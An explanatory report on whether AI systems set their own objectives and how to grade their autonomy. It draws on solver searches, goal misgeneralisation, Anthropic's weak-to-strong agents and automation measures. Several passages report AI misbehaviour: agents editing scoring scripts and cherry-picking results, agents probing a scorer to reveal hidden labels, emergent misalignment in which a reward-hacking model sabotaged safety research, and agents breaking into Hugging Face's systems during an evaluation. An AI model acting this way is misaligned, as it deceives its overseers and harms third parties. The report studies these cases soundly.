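|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 655,000 | 35,000 | 19-fold |
| 1,810 | 3,097,000 | 125,000 | 25-fold |
| 2,560 | more than 25,000,000 | 655,000 | more than 38-fold |

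The last figure is a minimum because the starting solver had solved fewer than half of the problems when the test stopped at 25 million steps. The comparison is in steps rather than seconds, and it shows only that one kind of solver improved, not that it beats every other 3-SAT program.

To find out how much the voting contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran the search again with different objectives. They compared the results using a measure they chose themselves, "reach", which is the largest problem size at which a solver succeeds on more than half of 100 problems within a set number of steps.

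| Objective used in the search | Final reach (variables) | New designs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting solver) | 453 | 0 |
| Voting, with the reviewing agent | 1,280 | 166 |
| Voting, without the reviewing agent | 905 | 166 |
| The expert's objective, first run | 2,560 | 166 |
| The expert's objective, second run | 640 | 166 |
| One objective written by a language model | 905 | 62 |
| Share of 320-variable problems solved | 453 | 62 |

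The original search, which also used voting, reached 1,810 variables. The expert's objective produced both the best and the worst results with 166 designs. The first run with that objective reached the largest size in the test schedule and found the fastest solver in the study, which needed 68,000 steps at 1,810 variables, compared with 125,000 for design 340. At 2,560 variables it needed 497,000 steps, compared with 655,000 for design 340, but the margins of error overlap.

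The 38-fold gain is therefore real, but it doesn't show that a system benefits from writing its own objectives. The same search with a fixed human objective did better in one run and much worse in another. Two runs of the same set-up can differ by a factor of four, so one or two runs of each method are too few to rank them.

There is better evidence that voting catches some bad candidates. The expert's objective fitted curves to a solver's results on smaller problems to predict how long it would take with 2,000 variables. Design 247 had been tested only up to 320 variables, where its results followed a favourable curve almost perfectly. The expert's objective ranked it second, ahead of design 340 in sixth place, although design 340 had already solved problems with 1,810 variables. Voting ranked design 247 172nd. The two methods mostly agreed, though, and their rankings of all the designs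 had a correlation of 0.961, where 1 means the same order.

People supplied the research goal, the starting solver, the first objective, the test schedule and the voting rule, including the 0.9. They also restricted what each agent could change. In early experiments with fewer restrictions, agents drifted from the goal, edited the scoring scripts and picked favourable results.

### The regress argument

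Zhang and colleagues considered using a higher objective to score the objectives, but noted that this "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level". The same problem leads to a general argument about whether a system could ever choose all of its objectives.

Suppose the plant company lets a system choose between two objectives for its app, accuracy and the number of users who return each week. To choose, the system needs a criterion for comparing them, such as the company's profit, and that criterion is itself an objective. If the system also chose profit, perhaps over public benefit, it needed another criterion for that choice. The system can't have made infinitely many such choices, so it must have started from at least one criterion that it didn't select by comparing alternatives.

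Letting the objectives set one another's weights doesn't avoid this. In the 3-SAT study, each objective's weight depended on votes from the others, but a fixed rule turned agreement into votes. In the bread example, a rule that rewarded disagreement could have made taster 3 the most influential and loaf D the winner.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that some criterion comes from outside the search, not that a person has to supply it.

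Training data can supply an objective. Nobody told SAGA's planner to add an objective for stability in the body at that point in the run. The idea that a drug should last long enough to work was presumably in the text its language model learned from, written by people who weren't setting an objective for SAGA.

Selection can also supply an objective. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without anyone scoring them, because those that survive the drug leave more descendants. Software that copied itself with small errors and competed for computers would evolve in the same way. A researcher could describe the result as maximising the number of copies, but nobody would have needed to choose that objective.

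The regress also applies to people. The baker may prefer good bread to cheap bread because of upbringing, appetite and pride, and didn't pick all of these from a list of alternatives. If the argument proved that machines can't set objectives, it would also prove that people can't. The argument still gives us a way to examine a claim that a system chose its own objective, by asking what criterion the system used and where that criterion came from.

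### Who answers for the objective

The baker's position resembles that of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions. Followers of Hume hold that beliefs should fit the world but that desires are beyond rational criticism, as a blog post on artificial intelligence explains (Oxford University Press, 2015). On this view, learning more can show people how to get what they want, but shouldn't change what they want. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Reasonable preferences*, quote Hume's most extreme example, a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched. Hume thought even this preference didn't go against reason.

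This view fits optimisation neatly, with desire supplying the objective and reason acting as the search procedure. The philosopher Sasha Mudd objects to it in an October 2026 Aeon essay, after hearing a computer scientist define intelligence as optimisation that improves with experience. Mudd sides with Immanuel Kant, who held that reason can also ask whether an end is worth pursuing, whether we can justify it, and whether it treats other people as persons or merely as tools. *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) quotes the essay at length and agrees with it.

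Mudd also fears that people who get used to systems predicting and serving their wants will lose confidence in asking "what ends deserve our allegiance". Downes (2026) quotes this in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a commentary with the same title as the essay. Downes admires the essay but disagrees with it. He points out that Hume's passions include a moral sense, which the essay doesn't discuss. A person with a moral sense could therefore condemn the destruction of the world on Hume's view too, though the objection would come from feeling and not from reason.

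None of the four systems did what Kant describes. SAGA's new index for rare-earth elements was a better means to a goal that people had set, and SAGA did not assess whether anyone needed the magnets. The designers built these systems to accept a goal, so this isn't evidence that a machine couldn't question one. A language model can write an argument against a goal, but Hume's and Kant's followers could disagree about whether it would then be judging the goal or only repeating judgements from its training text.

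Whichever philosopher is right, there is a practical reason to keep people responsible for objectives. Suppose the plant company lets a system revise the app's objective, and the system drops the penalty for calling poisonous berries edible because few users photograph berries. A user eats one and falls ill. That user can demand an explanation from the company, and a court can order it to pay compensation, but a scoring function can provide neither. The company can't excuse itself by saying that nobody chose the new objective, because it chose to let the system make the revision.

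This argument from accountability is about what people ought to do, whereas the regress is about what is possible. Accountability doesn't require people to write every objective. A restaurant owner answers for dishes that the chef invented, but can taste them, ask for changes and take them off the menu. The company similarly needs to be able to inspect its objective, change it and withdraw it.

Approving only the overall goal would not be enough. The system would have removed the penalty that protected users without changing the company's goal of a better plant app. SAGA's co-pilot mode lets scientists see each new objective before the search uses it, whereas autopilot leaves any check until afterwards. Even in co-pilot mode, a tired scientist who accepts every proposal is responsible for the objectives but has little control over them.

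### Novelty search

Every search described so far has had an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011) dropped it in *Abandoning Objectives*, where they used evolution to design controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. An ordinary search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, which led many of them into dead ends near it. This is the local maximum problem again, because a robot in a dead end has to move away from the exit before it can reach it.

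Novelty search instead rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new:

novelty = average distance to the k most similar results so far

In a difficult maze, novelty search found a way to the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the ordinary search found one in only 3 of 40. Robots that kept finishing in new places eventually had to explore beyond the dead ends.

Novelty search still scores each candidate and keeps those with high scores, so it has an objective in the sense used here, though one that changes as results accumulate. People also choose what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared where the robots finished. If they had compared how often the wheels changed direction, a robot could have scored well by wriggling on the spot. The baker would face the same choice, because looking for unusual colours would probably lead to burnt bread, while looking for unusual flavours might lead to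 a loaf worth selling.

The choice of measure worked because the maze was enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze so that robots could wander outside, the robots had endless new places to finish, and novelty search rarely reached the exit. Lehman and Stanley also needed a test for whether a robot had reached the exit, even though the search didn't select robots for reaching it.

*OMNI* (2023) leaves part of the choice of objective to a language model, which judges whether new tasks are interesting enough to learn. Nobody has to write a formula for interestingness, but the criterion again comes from training data, in this case largely human writing.

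### Goals that nobody wrote

A trained system can also end up pursuing a goal that neither people nor the system chose. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The network was rewarded for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

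The objective and the code that measured it were both correct. This was not reward hacking either, because the network missed the reward as well as the coin in the new levels. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards, so the scores did not favour learning one over the other. The problem became much less common when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels.

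In another of their games, the network earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

Language models show a related effect. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't tell the user about the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it praised the idea of AI enslaving people. When the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the apparent purpose of writing it must have influenced what the model learned.

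*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, reported a similar result with rewards. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged AI safety research in some tests, though no reward had encouraged sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. In both experiments, researchers designed the training to bring out the problem, so the results show that it can happen but don't measure how often it does in ordinary models.

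Mudd's essay cites a case from outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI had not given them that objective. Training may have given the agents a general tendency to investigate scorers, or they may simply have been looking for a way to score well in this evaluation. Langosco and colleagues could tell two possible goals apart by moving a coin, but they already knew which two to compare.

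## Judging how autonomous a system is

A system's autonomy is the share of the decisions in a piece of work that it makes without a person. Suppose a software firm tells the plant company that its AI improved the plant app "on its own". The firm could mean that a person chose every change and the AI wrote the code, or that the AI read users' complaints, decided what to fix and released a new version overnight. To judge how autonomous the AI was, the company has to list the decisions and find out whether a person or the AI made each one.

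### Seven decisions

| Decision | Question to ask | Example from the plant app |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Who decided that this was worth working on? | recognising berries better, rather than saving battery |
| Objective | Who decided what counts as better? | accuracy, minus a penalty for slow answers |
| Measurement | Who wrote the code that computes the score, and who could change it? | the evaluator and its test photographs |
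| Search space | Who decided which candidates were allowed? | any change to the recognition code, but not to the camera settings |
| Search procedure | Who decided how to pick the next candidate? | an evolutionary search with 1,000 trials |
| Candidates | Who proposed the individual candidates? | each new version of the program |
| Acceptance | Who decided that the result was good enough? | releasing the winner to users |

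The answer to each question can be people, the system or both. The best evidence is in the project's records, such as the instructions people wrote, the starting code, the list of files the system could edit and the history of changes to the evaluator. A press release announcing that an AI "discovered" something usually covers only the question about candidates.

The company should also ask what happened before the run that the firm describes. Suppose the firm ran a search, found that the winning program relied on the location stored in each photograph, changed the evaluator and started again. If the seventh run needed no help after six such corrections, the firm can truthfully say that nobody intervened in that run, even though it depended on people's earlier changes to the evaluator. AlphaEvolve's users worked in much this way, with several short runs and repairs to the evaluator before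 each long search.

The company has to ask the seven questions about each nested search because the answers can differ, as they did in a research project Anthropic published in April 2026.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong language model on labels from a weak one, some of which are wrong. They look for training methods that make the strong model much better than the weak one.

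Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would score 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would score 79.4%.

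Two of the project's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task where the model predicts which of two chat answers people prefer. Their best PGR (performance gap recovered) was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours between them at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent had its own computing environment and could share findings and code with the others. Nobody told the agents what steps to follow. In earlier trials, a fixed routine of proposing, planning, testing and training worked less well because it led agents to run full experiments before checking doubtful ideas on a small scale.

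Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) sums up the division of labour: "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." That is fair only if direction-setting is defined broadly. People chose the problem, the score, the two models and the data. They wrote the scoring service and kept the correct labels where the agents couldn't read them. They also worked hard to remove shortcuts, for example by balancing right and wrong answers at every difficulty level in the coding data.

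People also gave each agent a different starting direction, and these directions improved the results even though they were vague. When the researchers ran nine agents without them, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score.

Within those limits, the agents made decisions that researchers normally make, including writing objectives for their own searches. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, used an evolution strategy to adjust the strong model. The strategy rewarded changes that made the model's predictions confident and kept them consistent when the two chat answers swapped places. An agent chose that objective, but people had chosen PGR as the measure of the whole method.

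### How good the agents' result was

The comparison with the two researchers was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also had the researchers' code for the published methods, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. As the researchers acknowledge, this made the test data part of the search, so some of the 0.97 may be due to luck. One agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.

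The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels for the examples they were least sure about. On the coding data, agents wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. Limiting submissions stopped the score-watching only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours.

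Tests on other data suggest that the gain was not all luck or cheating. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on coding.

The strong model in the experiments had 4 billion weights, and the result didn't carry over to a full-sized model. One of the agents' methods had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way to do it. The project doesn't show that the agents' ideas work at scale, but testing one method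 on one large model is too little to show that they fail.

In a follow-up in August, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception and flattery. The best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Here too, people had designed the scores that the agents were improving.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the seven questions to five systems from this report. For nested searches, it describes the outermost one.

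| Decision | Network training | AlphaEvolve | Autoresearch | SAGA on autopilot | Weak-to-strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | people | people | people | people | people |
| Objective | people | people | people | both | people |
| Measurement | people | people | people | both | people |
| Search space | people | people | people | people | both |
| Search procedure | people | people | both | people | system |
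| Candidates | system | system | system | system | system |
| Acceptance | people | people | people | both | people |

Some of these entries are debatable. SAGA has "both" in three rows because it can add to its users' objectives, write the code for those objectives and end the search, though chemists had to find out whether the molecules worked. In autoresearch, a person writes the instructions and the agent decides what to try next. The weak-to-strong agents could use any method, but only on the models and data that people supplied.

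Counting the entries is a poor way to rank the systems, because it gives choosing an optimiser the same weight as choosing the problem. SAGA took over part of the objective, while the weak-to-strong agents took over the search procedure. Which is more autonomous depends on which decision matters more to the person asking.

### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers have been grading autonomy since long before language models existed. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which was about remotely operated underwater machines. At level 1, a person makes all the decisions. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 7, it does the whole job and then reports what it did. Level 10 is the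 only level at which the computer decides both whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade a system by the role left to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it has to ask permission before every action.

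Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) grades tasks instead of systems. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how far current AI automates each one:

| Level | What the AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
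| 1, marginal | occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2, assists | a real speed-up on parts of the task, which a person still drives |
| 3, collaborates | large parts of the task, under a person's close direction |
| 4, leads | most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | the whole task, with little or no human involvement |

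Rating individual tasks reveals differences that a single grade for "AI research" would hide. For example, an AI might lead the monitoring of a training run but contribute almost nothing to deciding which run comes next. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. It also warns that future systems might improve AI in a way that doesn't resemble today's research, and a list of today's tasks would miss this.

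All three scales leave open where a task begins. If the task is to raise the PGR on a given set of data, the weak-to-strong agents come close to level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, because they worked for days without anyone prescribing the steps. If the task is to find out how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, level 4 would be generous, because people had already turned that question into a score.

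### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the result as one of three measurements meant to give the public a view into AI companies. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. If 26% was at level 4, then at least 64% was at level 3, where people direct the AI closely. Anthropic rated none of the measured work at level 5.

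At level 4, a person still makes the request and approves the output. Some of the coverage made the 26% sound more autonomous than that. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes that share of the work as driven by Claude, which suggests that Claude chose what to work on.

The figure also has weaknesses as a measurement. Anthropic had its own models rate data from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might rate work by models too generously, and outsiders can't check the records. The percentage also depends on how one divides the work into tasks. If an AI leads two tasks out of ten, its share is 20%. Counting five of the other eight as a single task raises that share to two out of six, or 33%, though the work is the same. The rise from under 1% to 26% is more informative than the 26% itself, if Anthropic used the same method for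 both months.

Nothing was found to reach level 5, partly because the definition is demanding. As Mint describes it, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. That covers every row of the seven-decision table. Epoch AI's own wording allows a little human involvement and doesn't require the AI to find the problem.

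METR, an outside organisation, has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says research there advances mainly with help from AI and not through fully autonomous contributions, although there are signs that these will soon matter more. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

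METR's report therefore supports the claim that Anthropic's research isn't fully autonomous, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying the details would show other companies how to go faster.

### OpenAI's research intern and an independent test

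OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities and choose the problems, and a task is only "well defined" once somebody has said what a good result would be. OpenAI judged its own system, using its own measurements. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

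Tasks without a ready-made score are harder. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the results contrast sharply with those of the weak-to-strong project, where the agents had a score at every step to show whether they were getting closer.

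### Why it matters who set the goal

Of the seven questions, many people would ask only who set the goal, and there are good reasons to care about that one in particular.

How autonomous a system is affects who deserves credit for its results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude from their own project that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. If they are right, the people who turned a vague worry about supervision into a PGR score did the harder part, and an announcement that mentions only the agents credits the wrong party.

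It also affects who has to answer for the result, as when the plant app lost its penalty for calling poisonous berries edible.

The third reason is speed. If only people can set goals, then people limit how fast the work can go. The usual way to calculate this limit is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In this formula, h is the share of the original working time taken up by work that people must still do at their old pace, and s is the speed-up of everything else. Suppose people spend 10% of the original time choosing directions. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes 5.3 times faster. If AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the project goes 9.2 times faster, and no matter how fast the AI is, the project can't go more than ten times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, makes a related argument that faster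 coding can raise output only so far where other work is a strict bottleneck.

Anthropic shows signs of such a limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports the company's finding that its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

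But a waiting agent may need only a routine approval, and the company could remove that delay by giving the agent more permissions. The 80% figure shows that human attention is scarce, but it doesn't show that people's choice of goals delays the work.

### Why goal-setting is a poor test on its own

We would still call a scientist autonomous if her employer assigned her to work on malaria but she decided which experiments to run, when to give up on an idea and what to conclude. By the same standard, the weak-to-strong agents had considerable autonomy, even though someone else chose their objective, PGR.

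The test also fails to separate systems that plainly differ. People chose the problem for all five systems in the table, so judging by that row alone would put nine agents running a week of experiments in the same category as an ordinary training run, which follows a fixed formula from start to finish.

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that relying on people to choose research directions may not slow AI progress much. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. If people spend their time setting directions, which is a small share of the work, each of them can steer far more of it than before. Progress would then compound even if AI never learned to set directions itself.

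This is compatible with Amdahl's law, since a fivefold speedup is still large. The argument is weaker where one direction leads to success and most others don't, because extra experiments in the wrong direction don't help. Anthropic reports that its staff now have more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and that checking code has become a bottleneck.

METR's assessment offers some outside evidence that progress can speed up while people stay in charge. The Indian Express reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae, METR also estimates the overall speedup at about double, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the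 cause.

METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, employees thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

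Someone who asked only whether AI had begun to set its own goals would also miss a much smaller acceleration. METR (2026) had raised this point in May, when it criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes a scale that measures the effect directly. On that scale, an AI that accelerates research labour five times is as useful to a company as having all its employees work five times faster. Research itself would speed up by less if it also had to wait for computing power.

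### Choosing the next step

The line between setting goals and carrying them out may also be moving. After choosing a problem, a researcher still makes many smaller choices about what to try next. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea.

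Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic says it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model had better judgement than the researchers. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these figures held generally, the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher chose poorly in over two-thirds of all moments. Nobody has reported how common such moments are, though it would be unusual for a researcher to go wrong that often.

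A model that often helps when a researcher has gone astray is still valuable, provided someone can tell when that has happened. The judge in Anthropic's test knew how the session ended, but a researcher in the middle of a session has to decide whether to take the model's advice without knowing if they have gone astray. Choosing a next step is also a much narrower task than deciding what a company should work on next year.

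### What a system can do without asking

A human-set goal doesn't limit what a system will do in pursuit of it, though people sometimes treat it as a safeguard. For example, METR found that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were mainly trying to understand a scorer. Judging how dangerous a system is therefore also requires asking what it could reach and who could have stopped it.

Anthropic's September figures, as Mint reports them, give a partial answer for one company. About 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made in August. It isn't clear from the rate alone whether the agents rarely attempted anything harmful or the monitor missed some of their attempts.

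A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a person.
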